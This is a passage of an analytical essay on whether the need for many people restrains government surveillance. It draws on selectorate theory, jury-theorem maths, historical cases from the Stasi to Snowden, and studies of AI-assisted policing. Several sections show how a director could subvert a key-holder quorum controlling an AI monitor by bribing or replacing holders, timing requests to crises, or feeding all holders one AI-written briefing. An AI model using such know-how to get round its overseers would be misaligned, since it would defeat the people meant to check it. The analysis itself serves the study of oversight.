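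In a 3-of-5 scheme, by contrast, three refusals stop the extension. This is the quorum's clearest advantage over relying on many people, but it depends on the holders' job security. Suppose the director can dismiss any holder who refuses and appoint a replacement who also has a 0.2 probability of consenting. On average he has to try 15 people to find three who consent, and five are already in place, so he needs about ten replacements. At one a month, that takes less than a year, and outsiders might mistake it for ordinary turnover.

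### The price of a small group

The director could also keep the same holders and pay them. Selectorate theory, which explains how leaders stay in office, gives a reason a small group is cheaper to buy than a large one. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and contracts, or with public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everybody.

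In their example, a leader has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, each would get $20, so the money and the public good are worth the same to them.

Suppose the director has $3 million for bribes. He could offer $1 million to each of three holders, but only $2,000 each to half of the 3,000 staff. To prevent leaks he would have to pay all 3,000, since one unpaid clerk could still talk. Bribing more people is also riskier. If each person he approaches has a 1% chance of reporting him, he runs about a 3% risk of being reported when he approaches three people, and is practically certain to be reported when he approaches 1,500.

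The $1 million is the most he could pay each holder, and the actual price may be much lower. In a talk for Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*, one of the theory's creators said that a leader has to pay supporters just enough that they wouldn't do better by defecting to a rival. A holder who would gain nothing by refusing may therefore accept little. Three thousand staff are harder to satisfy with private favours, so a director who depends on them has more reason to run a programme that most of them think worthwhile.

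The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal: if they help a rival into power, the rival may not keep them on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that this risk is greater when *W*/*S*, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, is small. If a leader needs three supporters from a pool of 300, a defector has only a 1% chance of a place in the next coalition. A key holder whom any of 300 officials could replace is in a similar position, if the post is well paid and the director controls who gets it. The parallel is loose because key holders approve requests rather than choose the leader, and a holder with a single fixed term has no reappointment to lose.

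Researchers disagree about how well the theory fits real governments. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) re-ran 70 of the original statistical results with a proper control for democracy. In 28 cases the effect of coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in five it was significant in the opposite direction. In their reply, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests, in which coalition size had the predicted, significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

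Coalition size is hard to separate from everything else that makes a country democratic, but a laboratory experiment avoids that problem. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2017) had leaders divide winnings within a group before the group decided whether to keep them as leaders. Leaders who needed only a few supporters were more likely to reward particular individuals. Neither the experiment nor the country data involved key holders, so they support the quorum comparison only indirectly. Even without data, it is clear that a fixed sum provides more per person when divided among three people than among 3,000.

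### When people move together

Most of these calculations treat people as independent, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result about voting, if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong and they decide independently, a majority is more reliable than one member and approaches certainty as the group grows. If each holder independently consents to a bad request with probability 0.2, a majority consents 5.8% of the time in a group of five, 1.2% in a group of eleven and 0.1% in a group of twenty-one.

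Holders who read the same briefing and watch the same news are unlikely to decide independently. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as causes of correlated votes, and notes that adding voters achieves little when the correlation is high. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme example, in which everyone always votes the same way. The bad request would then succeed 20% of the time whether there were five holders or five thousand.

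A milder case is probably more realistic. Suppose one request in ten arrives during a crisis, such as the week after a bombing, when each holder consents with probability 0.8. At other times the probability is about 0.13, so the average is still 0.2. A 3-of-5 quorum now approves 11% of bad requests, nearly twice as many as before. Requiring a majority of twenty-one holders only reduces this to 10%, because a majority nearly always consents in a crisis. A director who can choose when to ask will wait for a crisis, when the 3-of-5 quorum approves 94% of bad requests.

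Researchers often model such dependence as the influence of an outside opinion leader on the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that influence into standard measures of correlation, so results from one kind of model can be used in the other. In a quorum, the opinion leader could be the director who writes the briefing or an AI model that summarises each request for all five holders.

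The correlations between pairs of holders might not reveal the danger that all of them will consent together. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Kaniovski showing that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Suppose three holders each consent half the time and all three must agree. If they are independent, they all consent one time in eight. If instead the number of consents is always odd, there are four possible outcomes, since either all three consent or exactly one of them does. When these are equally likely, any two holders still look independent, yet all three consent one time in four. If the number of consents is always even, all three never consent together.

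*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for independent, equally reliable voters, in which the chance that the majority is right depends on its margin. If five holders are each right 80% of the time, and good and bad requests are equally common, a 5–0 approval is right 99.9% of the time, but a 3–2 approval is right only 80% of the time, the same as one holder's opinion. If the signature is the same either way, the public can't tell from it whether the approval was unanimous or narrow.

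Correlation affects the 3,000 staff as well. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would leak, and in the tenth a scandal raises each person's chance of leaking to 1 in 1,000. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year falls from 26% to 9.5%, because leakers tend to come forward in the same year, when one would have been enough.

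However, correlation can make refusals by staff more effective. If each of the 3,000 refuses independently with probability 0.1, about 300 refuse, and the chance that half the staff do is practically zero. If they all follow one another, the whole workforce might refuse one time in ten, and no agency can replace everyone in a week. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* models this kind of coordination in a regime facing strong dissent. Agents who expect others to disobey an order to repress will disobey it too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order.

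Such a walkout takes coordination, which may fail. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that when members of an autocratic elite have conflicting interests, they may be unable to agree on when or how to challenge a dictator, even where power is widely shared. Key holders have an easier task. The monitor stays at its 200 names until three of them consent, so they can block the extension without having met.

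## What clerks, agents and informants restrained in the past

Governments ran surveillance with large staffs for centuries, so there is some historical evidence of how often those people refused, stalled or leaked. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, employed so many watchers that if a large staff is enough to restrain a secret police, it should have restrained the Stasi.

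### The Stasi

By the late 1980s, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. In a country of about 16 million, that was one employee for every 176 people. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informants, from research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who estimated that about 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi at some point. Frantz's *The Tools of Dictatorship* puts the number for 1989 alone at 500,000 or more, which is hard to reconcile with BStU's figure.

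The ministry needed so many people because nearly all its work was manual. Its staff steamed open letters, read them and resealed them, and listened to phone calls and typed up what they heard. Case officers met informants in borrowed flats and wrote a report on each meeting. The files eventually filled about 111 kilometres of shelves. Volinz (2025), in *Authoritarian Surveillance*, calls the gap between what states collect and what people can process the most basic paradox of surveillance.

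This expense did protect people, though mostly outside East Germany. Frantz points out that most dictatorships lacked both the resources and the skills to imitate the East German model. A country with the population of the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time officers to match it.

Conscience seems to have done very little to restrain Stasi officers. The Stasi chose its recruits carefully, often from the families of existing officers, and paid them well. The film *The Lives of Others* (2006) imagines a Stasi captain who secretly protects the playwright he is spying on, but Hubertus Knabe, who ran the memorial at the Stasi's main Berlin prison, objected that no real officer had done such a thing. DW reports that when the film came out, former Stasi employees were holding a public meeting where they accused their victims of lying.

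The few officers who turned against the ministry took great risks. Werner Stiller fled to West Germany in 1979 with secret documents, and East Germany executed another officer, Werner Teske, in 1981 for planning something similar. Both worked in foreign espionage, so neither did much to help the East Germans whose letters the ministry was opening.

Informants could refuse more easily. Someone the Stasi tried to recruit could tell friends, which usually ended the matter because an informant is useless once people know. The case officer then looked for someone else. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash later read his Stasi file and tracked down people who had contributed to it. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that all but one agreed to talk, and that he found every story understandable. An informant who passed on gossip about a colleague didn't have to approve of the whole system,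 or even think about it.

Refusal mattered more at the last stage, when officials had to act against a crowd. Before the large Leipzig demonstration of 9 October 1989, some members of the factory militias refused to turn out. About 70,000 people marched that evening, and local officials decided not to stop them. The Stasi knew a lot about the organisers, but it could do little with that knowledge without people willing to use force.

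East Germans had long known that the Stasi was watching them, but not who was informing on whom. They could read their files only after the state collapsed, and the Stasi tried to prevent even that. Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* describes how the Stasi set out to destroy millions of documents in 1989, but many survived, including some that had already been shredded and put in sacks. Although some 280,000 people worked for it at once, the Stasi kept most of its individual operations secret for as long as it held power.

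### René Carmille's slow punch cards

René Carmille ran the statistical service of Vichy France, the government that collaborated with Germany after the defeat of 1940. He was an army official with a background in intelligence and an expert on punched-card machines, which could sort millions of records by any characteristic coded on the cards. He was also building a file of demobilised soldiers under cover of civilian statistics, so that France could one day raise an army again.

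*Justice pour René Carmille* (Lévy, 2020) presents Carmille as a saboteur. In July 1941, his service held a census of occupations in the unoccupied zone, and question 11 asked whether the respondent was "of Jewish race". According to Lévy, Carmille accepted the question as a decoy, and his service used the answers only to excuse a few young men from compulsory youth camps.

That summer the government also forced Jews to register separately, and its commission for Jewish affairs held about 110,000 of the resulting forms. The commission wanted Carmille's machines to process them. He could not refuse, so he agreed, pleaded technical problems and told his regional offices orally to go slowly. After more than two and a half years, they had produced only an unfinished table of totals with no names. His service also used death notices to supply resisters and Jews with convincing false identity cards.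 The Gestapo arrested and tortured him in February 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp in January 1945.

Other historians are much less admiring. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) count Carmille among the heads of statistical agencies who took advantage of the occupation to propose large new data collections, and so exposed vulnerable groups to further risk. His service helped design a national identity card with a personal number, and it ran a compulsory register of changes of address, which became a valuable tool of repression. In 1943, Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive the new card, stamped with the word "Juif". Even the delays are ambiguous, since the cards came out months late partly because his staff kept finding mistakes on the forms and partly because the stamping machines were slow and scarce.

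Popular accounts credit Carmille with saving tens of thousands of lives, which is doubtful. When French police arrested 13,152 Jews in Paris in July 1942, they relied mainly on a card index that the Paris police had built and Carmille didn't control. More than 7,000 officers took part. The police had planned to arrest roughly twice as many people as they did, and they fell short partly because some officers had passed on warnings.

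The Netherlands had no such obstruction. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who headed its population registry, had adapted a general register of residents into special registers of Jews and Gypsies. Seltzer and Anderson give death rates of 73% for Jews in the Netherlands, 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The three countries differed in many other ways, including how the Germans governed them and how easily people could hide, so the registrars' conduct can explain only part of the gap. More persuasive evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. The best explanation is that many of the refugees had avoided registration.

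Whatever Carmille intended, his stalling worked because his superiors couldn't tell sabotage from ordinary bureaucratic trouble. A key holder can't stall for long, because the director will soon notice that a consent is missing and know whose it is.

### The signature President Bush needed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The agency also collected metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. The president renewed the programme about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified each renewal as lawful. At first John Yoo was the only lawyer with permission to review the programme in the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law, and he approved it. After he left in 2003, his successors read his opinions and concluded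 that part of the programme had no legal basis.

In March 2004, the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was running the department. Comey refused to certify the next renewal. On the evening of 10 March, two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, and he refused as well. Bush renewed the programme the next day with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to change the programme.

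The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk later that month. In July, the secret court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance approved the same kind of collection under a different law, and the agency resumed it. The warrantless wiretapping and the bulk collection of phone records continued throughout. Some of the country's most senior law officers had therefore won a pause of about four months in one part of the programme, and court supervision of it afterwards. None of them had to resign, because the president gave way.

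The attorney general's certificate resembled a veto held by one key holder, except that the surveillance could technically run without it, and the White House replaced it within a day. A cryptographic lock might have prevented that. But Bush changed his mind because he faced losing much of the Justice Department's leadership at once, in an election year, for reasons that would surely have come out. Key holders would have the same influence only if their resignations were also embarrassing.

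### Leaks from a telephone exchange and a contractor

The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, having held the story for a year after the White House asked it not to publish. One of its sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had called the paper from a pay phone. FBI agents later searched his home, but the government never charged him.

The story prompted Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, to come forward. In 2003 he had worked in a San Francisco building where optical splitters copied the internet traffic passing through AT&T's cables and sent the copy to a locked room that only staff with NSA clearance could enter. Klein worked out the room's purpose from wiring documents and kept some of them. In early 2006 he took them to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that was suing AT&T over the surveillance. They became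 the group's main evidence, but in 2008 Congress gave the phone companies retroactive immunity, and the courts dismissed the case.

Klein's job was to connect cables, and he had no authority to stop anything. But he had seen enough of the equipment to understand it, and AT&T couldn't dismiss him because he had retired. Employees of communications companies have not always disclosed surveillance. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams under an arrangement called SHAMROCK, and no company employee exposed it in those thirty years. NSA analysts were eventually picking out about 150,000 telegrams a month to read.

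Edward Snowden's leak had the largest effect. Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, and his earlier work as a systems administrator had given him access to far more than any single task required. In June 2013 he gave journalists thousands of documents, including a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this bulk collection was unlawful, and Congress ended it in that form the same year. But Congress renewed the law behind the PRISM programme in 2018 and 2024. The United States charged Snowden with espionage offences, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

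Documents made the difference here, as they had for Klein. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, had raised concerns years earlier, first through official channels and then with a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed in 2011, but his career was over.

In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander said that the agency planned to cut the number of its systems administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. The leaks had given the agency a security reason to remove people who were in a position to leak.

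### The Unit 8200 letter

Refusing in public is rarer than leaking. In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, wrote to the prime minister and the army's leadership saying they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. They objected that the unit gathered information on people who had nothing to do with violence. Some described collecting information on people's sexual orientation, debts and illnesses, which Israeli agencies could use to pressure those people into becoming informants.

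The signatories could describe the kind of work they did but not particular operations. The defence minister condemned them, and about 200 other reservists from the unit signed a letter opposing theirs. In early 2015 the army dismissed the 43 signatories from reserve duty. There is no sign that the unit changed what it collected. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the unit had built a system to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls.

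The reservists never met the people they listened to, but they knew a great deal about them, perhaps more than a police officer learns during an arrest. Distance seems not to have kept this knowledge from troubling them. But 43 people were too few to slow a unit of several thousand, and the army could replace them. Three key holders with the same objection could have blocked a new programme, if the government had let such people become holders.

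### When many people cooperate

So far the people in the chain have had little effect because most of them did their jobs. In Nazi Germany, many people outside the chain volunteered to help.

Robert Gellately's *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990) examines the surviving files of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, in the Würzburg area. The office there had fewer than thirty officials for a district of more than 800,000 people. Gellately studied 175 cases in which the Gestapo pursued people for forbidden contact between Jews and non-Jews. About 57% started with a report from the public, and hardly any started with the Gestapo's own observations. Many informers had private motives, such as a quarrel with a neighbour. The police didn't have to pay for this help, but they had to sort through many false accusations.

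In *Nazi Terror* (1999), Eric Johnson qualified this picture using files from Krefeld and other Rhineland towns. He argued that the Gestapo itself took the initiative against Jews and communists, and that denunciation mattered more in minor cases against ordinary Germans. Even so, a small force could frighten a large population because enough people were willing to give it names. Tips from the public could help an AI monitor in the same way.

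Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes an unusually clear offer to refuse, though the task was killing rather than surveillance. In July 1942, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 men in occupied Poland, told his men they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly people of the village of Józefów. He then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Others asked to be excused or slipped away once the shooting had begun. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided it in the end, while the rest killed about 1,500 people.

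Those who declined faced taunts from their comrades but no serious punishment. Browning thought that most of the others went along partly because refusing meant leaving an ugly task to the rest. They did so even though they were very close to their victims, so seeing what is done and to whom doesn't guarantee that people will object. The refusals didn't save the village, because the battalion needed only some of its men to shoot.

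In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision in different ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Despite the similar name, this is nearly the opposite of the many-hands check. Spreading a task among many people also gives each of them a reason to think someone else is responsible for the outcome.

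Thompson would judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and could have done. He rejects blaming only the person at the top, which ignores how much discretion subordinates have, and blaming the whole organisation, which treats the official who objected the same as the one who pushed the policy through. He also doesn't accept "someone else would have done it" as a full excuse. Judging 3,000 staff this way would take years of inquiry, but judging five key holders would be fairly easy, provided that somebody records how each of them answered. If the only record is a joint signature, it will still be hard to tell how responsible each of them is.

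### Staff who spied on their partners

A larger staff also means more people who can misuse their access. Techdirt's *Details Reveal NSA Track Record Of Flagrant Abuse* (2013) reports that for months after Snowden's leaks, the NSA and its defenders said nobody had found signs of deliberate abuse. Then it emerged that there had been about one wilful violation a year, some nicknamed "LOVINT" because the target was a love interest.

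In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general (2013) described twelve confirmed cases of misuse since the start of 2003. Eight involved a current or former partner. One employee suspected her husband of an affair and had the agency's systems collect calls on an unfamiliar number she had found in his phone. A serviceman looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise. In the longest case, from about 1998 to 2003, a man posted abroad listened to the calls of foreign women. It ended when a woman he was sleeping with suspected he was listening to her calls and told a colleague.

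Routine audits caught only four of the twelve. Another five came out because the employees reported themselves, were under investigation for something else or took a polygraph test. One of these had gone unnoticed for seven years. Seven of the twelve left before the agency could discipline them, and the letter mentions no criminal prosecutions. Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency of that size, but since so many surfaced through confessions, the real total is probably higher.

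A quorum has a clear advantage against abuse of this kind. If every search for a new person needed three signatures, an employee who wanted to check on a husband would have to persuade three strangers that he was a legitimate target. But the holders would have to approve each search, which would take a great deal of their time. A quorum that only controls whether the monitor may expand would not stop an analyst who already has access to its contents. Good audits might achieve nearly as much with less effort, as the serviceman's searches came to light in four days.

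### Judging the record

All of these cases are known because somebody exposed them, or because a regime fell and left its files behind. The secrets that insiders kept are missing, as they are from the scandals in Grimes's leak model. Quiet foot-dragging is also missing, because a clerk who loses a file on purpose leaves the same traces as one who loses it by accident, and Carmille gave his instructions orally so that there would be nothing to find. After the war, officials also had an incentive to describe ordinary delays as resistance. The orders that leaders never gave because they expected their staff to disobey are the hardest to count. These problems bias the record in both directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

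Friction is still the best-supported part of the many-hands check. East Germany needed a large workforce to watch its citizens, and few other dictatorships could do the same. This need for labor restrained surveillance without depending on anyone's courage, but it was a weaker restraint where the public did the watching without pay, as in Würzburg.

The Stasi needed more officers and informants to watch more people. The splitters in San Francisco copied everybody's traffic with about the same effort as a much narrower tap, so by 2003, long before current AI, collecting more data no longer required more people. Surveillance was still limited by how much people could sift and interpret.

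Moral engagement was a poor predictor of refusal. Most of the men at Józefów obeyed even though they stood next to their victims, while Klein objected after looking at cables. Those who acted seem to have seen enough of the programme to judge it as a whole, as Comey and Snowden did. Key holders could also judge it if the requests they receive include an honest description of the programme.

The public learned of these programmes late. The warrantless wiretapping ran for four years before the press reported it, and the bulk collection of phone records ran for nearly twelve before documents proved it. Sometimes no insider came forward. The FBI's COINTELPRO operations against political groups began in 1956 and stayed secret until burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971. Leaks have therefore done more to end or correct existing programmes than to prevent new ones. A quorum can prevent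 an expansion, but it may never reveal that anyone asked for one.

Governments mostly secured the cooperation of the people who carried out surveillance by ordinary administrative means, without having to bribe or threaten thousands of them. The Stasi selected its recruits, the White House cleared one agreeable lawyer, and the Israeli army dismissed the reservists who objected. But selection is never perfect in a large organisation. The NSA investigated the backgrounds of everyone it cleared and gave many of them polygraph tests, and it still let Snowden in. A government that has to choose only five people can check each of them far more thoroughly.

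## How much of the work AI has taken over

A government can choose five key holders more carefully than it can choose the thousands of people who carry out surveillance. As long as it needs those thousands, the many-hands check survives alongside the quorum. If software does their work, the quorum has to restrain the government almost alone. Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues forecast this change, but there is little evidence of how far it has gone. Researchers have calculated the cost of tracking a suspect, estimated the number of informants in China and measured hiring by Chinese police. There seems to be no public count of the transcribers, analysts or case officers that AI has replaced at any intelligence agency.

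### The price of following a car

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of Jones, a suspect whose car the police had tracked by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protection of privacy had been practical, because following someone for weeks took a large team. He gave no figures for this, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

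The estimates use a rate of $50 an hour for an FBI agent's time. Following a car covertly through a city takes about five cars, one for each direction the target might take and one to drive ahead. With one agent in each car and running costs of $5 an hour per car, this costs $275 an hour. Two agents need an hour to fit a GPS tracker and another hour to remove it, and the tracker's service fee is about $40 a month. The agents' hours in the table follow from these assumptions.

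| Method | Agents' hours in the field over 28 days | Cost over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 3,360 | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 1,348 | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | 4 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | 0 | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

In the protest example, following the 200 suspects with five cars each would take about 3,360 agents working 50 hours a week. Sixteen agents, each working one week, could fit and remove 200 GPS trackers. At the cheapest phone company's price, four weeks of location data on all 4,000 people in the crowd would cost $120,000, about as much as following a single car for 18 days.

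GPS trackers and phone company records don't require AI, so this part of the many-hands check had mostly disappeared before AI could have removed it. Bankston and Soltani's figures also leave out the cost of the equipment and of reading the data afterwards. AI would save the most labour in reading the data.

They proposed a legal rule to replace the lost practical limits on surveillance. Courts should treat the use of a new tracking technique as a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes tracking at least ten times cheaper than the previous technique did. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A beeper passes this test because using one costs more than a third as much as following someone with five cars, but a GPS tracker fails.

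The phone companies' charges date from 2009, and since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling the police have generally needed a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations. But police departments now also use cameras that record every passing car, before anyone is a suspect. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, one American company, Flock Safety, scans twenty billion vehicles a month. Its software checks number plates against databases and alerts officers within seconds.

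People still install the cameras, but many of the installers don't work for the police. *Surveillance Deputies* (2023), an article in the Law & Society Review, describes how civilians buy and install devices such as Ring doorbells, whose recordings the authorities then regularly try to obtain. A telephone engineer could refuse to attach a particular tap, whereas a householder who fits a doorbell to catch parcel thieves has already installed the camera and recorded the footage before any police officer asks for it.

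### Informants and five-person teams in China

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation, although technology has greatly increased its reach. Journalists, by contrast, often present China as the country where machines have taken over the work of surveillance.

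Using figures pieced together from local yearbooks, police gazetteers and policing textbooks, Pei estimates that China has 60,000 to 100,000 domestic secret police, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. By his figures, the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165 people. At that ratio, China would need about 8.4 million, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024).

This saves less labour than it appears to, because other people do much of the work. Ordinary police stations do the routine watching under the secret police's direction, with help from universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. Pei also estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly unpaid. That is 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, close to East Germany's share of about 1.2%, so China seems to have saved labour on officers but hardly any on informants.

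Officials and informants check where people on the watch lists are, including repeat petitioners and former soldiers, because cameras and phone tracking can miss someone who wears a mask or leaves their phone at home. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target, the same number as in Bankston and Soltani's FBI team. Pei estimates that the two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, and he thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population began to protest. If he is right, a shortage of people still limits how far surveillance can grow in one of the most heavily monitored countries in the world.

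Pei's evidence is better for the past than for the present. His estimate of the number of secret police rests on a few places, such as the city of Puyang in 1993 and a district of Urumqi in 2012, and many of his examples of informants at work are from before 2010. In one, from 2008, informants in a Sichuan county warned the police that schoolteachers were organising a strike online. In 2026, software that reads messages could probably detect such a plan. Pei says outsiders know very little about how the technical side of the system works.

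Arash Beidollahkhani's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that AI has amplified networks of informants in countries such as China and Iran without replacing them. It offers no data. Its claim that people still interpret what the technology finds is doubtful as a forecast, because language models are getting better at interpreting text. It is more convincing about collecting information, since a colleague can report a joke told at dinner even if no microphone was nearby.

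Even if informants remain necessary, they may not restrain the government much. Each one supplies a little information and sees almost nothing of the programme, so the police lose only one source if an informant refuses, and a leak reveals only one case officer's interests. The need for the millions of informants Pei describes limits the scale of surveillance more than it creates potential whistleblowers.

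### What happened when police bought facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of AI's effect on security staff. It searches nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies, then compares those purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

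Local police in China bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places that buy the most already have unrest. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. When there was unrest elsewhere in the country, thunder and rain helped predict whether a given place would have some too.

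Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as much effect where they had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. It is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the test, but reaches the usual 5% level after adjusting for population.

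A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues think the software substitutes for patrol officers but still requires people to analyse its output.

If so, people are moving to other steps in the chain as well as leaving it. Patrol officers collect information and act on it, face to face with the people concerned, while desk officers sift and interpret it and may see more of the programme as a whole. But the study counts only new recruits, and an agency that recruits more slowly keeps its old staff for years. A department that had just paid for software might also have hired less because it had spent the money. The data end before police could have used today's language models, so they can't show whether the desk jobs have lasted.

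### False alarms and the people who check them

Confirming the identity of a known suspect is much easier than searching a whole population for unknown opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that this is mainly because opponents are rare. It gives the hypothetical example of a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat.

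Consider a country of ten million people, 1,000 of whom are real threats. A system that finds 990 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. If an analyst spends a day on each name, the agency needs about 400 analysts for a year. If each name gets 20 seconds, 70 analysts can finish in a day. The number of analysts the agency still needs therefore depends mostly on how much it cares about accuracy.

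Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A government can make the system less sensitive and miss more of its real opponents, or have people check every alert, which creates a backlog and loses the speed that made AI attractive. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

Better AI could greatly reduce false alarms even when real threats are rare, although they say it cannot change the arithmetic. At 99.99% accuracy, the same system would flag about 1,000 innocent people instead of 100,000, and half the names on the list would be real threats. Nobody has shown that a machine can predict political opposition that well, and the officials who define a "threat" may disagree about what it means. A second AI system could also recheck the flagged names, but it would help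 little if it made the same mistakes as the first, just as extra key holders help little if they all rely on one briefing.

A government needs people to check for false alarms only if it minds punishing the innocent. During the covid pandemic, China gave people colour-coded health passes on their phones, and a red one could keep them from travelling or even leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The officials didn't need an algorithm to find the depositors or a police team to visit each of them.

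### Merged databases and twenty-second checks

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems that governments or their suppliers had already put to use:

- Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States
- Police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which Israel's Unit 8200 developed to identify suspected militants in Gaza
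- The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang in western China
- Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro

Sania and colleagues chose systems that used AI, came from different kinds of political regime and had enough public documentation in English. They examined most of their sources in July and August 2025. They looked for features that help a government repress people, and left features that might prevent repression for later work. The six cases can therefore show how such systems weaken human checks, but not how often that happens. They also didn't measure how many staff the systems replaced.

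These systems let police use data that other offices had gathered for their own purposes. IJOP combines medical, biometric, utility and location records with data on second-hand cars. Moscow introduced Sfera so that passengers could pay by showing their faces, but it was also connected to public-service and passport databases, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people over protests. René Carmille could stall because the Vichy commission needed his office to process its forms, but police who can search another office's records directly don't have to ask an official like him.

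The AI was sometimes quite simple. IJOP used advanced software to recognise faces, but investigators found that basic rules, not machine learning, determined whom the police detained. Sania and colleagues conclude that these dangers don't depend on very capable models. This supports the suspicion that the check that needing many people places on surveillance could weaken long before AI can plan a coup.

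Lavender is the starkest case of a human check that became largely a formality. The Israeli military said that analysts verified whether each target met its legal criteria. According to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name and confirmed only that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, one person could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour day. Each analyst could still have refused, but had almost no time to find a reason. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, but this is unconfirmed.

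Flock requires officers to record why they searched its database, but their entries are often too vague for an auditor to use. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police departments all own cameras. Sania and colleagues found that this scattered ownership mainly made it harder to hold anyone responsible, though one might expect having many owners to act as a check. Informal sharing with local owners and police also let federal agencies get around some state restrictions.

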